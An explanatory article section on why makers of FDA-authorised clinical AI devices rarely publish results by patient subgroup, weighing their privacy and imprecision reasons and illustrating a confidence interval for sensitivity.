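### What makers publish, and why they leave groups out

Public information about authorised devices falls far short of these checklists. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* cites a scoping review of FDA-approved AI devices in which less than 4% had information on race or ethnicity, less than 19% on age subgroups and less than 1% on socioeconomic factors. Even a study that describes its patients may not give results for each group, as Walston and colleagues found for radiology products.

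None of the three figures from the FDA review concerns users or equipment. The Japanese review of radiology software looked for results by scanner maker but found few, and a scanner's maker is a poor indicator of its price.

According to the preprint, data may be missing because detailed records take time and staff to collect, and because privacy rules limit what a study can store. Makers may also fear that a poor result from a handful of patients will look like proof of a fault. The FDA accepts that some characteristics may be unavailable, particularly in existing data, but asks the maker to explain why and to justify using the data without them.

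Each reason has some merit. In a small clinic, a table row for one elderly patient from a minority group could identify that person. But privacy does not prevent makers from reporting results by camera model, and it rarely prevents them from reporting results by user training. If a patient group is too small to report safely, the maker can combine it with a similar group in the published results and give the regulator the full figures.

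Imprecision is a weaker excuse for leaving out a subgroup result, because a confidence interval shows how imprecise the estimate is. If a tool finds 9 of 10 diseased patients in a group, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%. A buyer who sees that interval knows the tool might miss four in ten of those patients, and can ask for a larger study before buying the tool.
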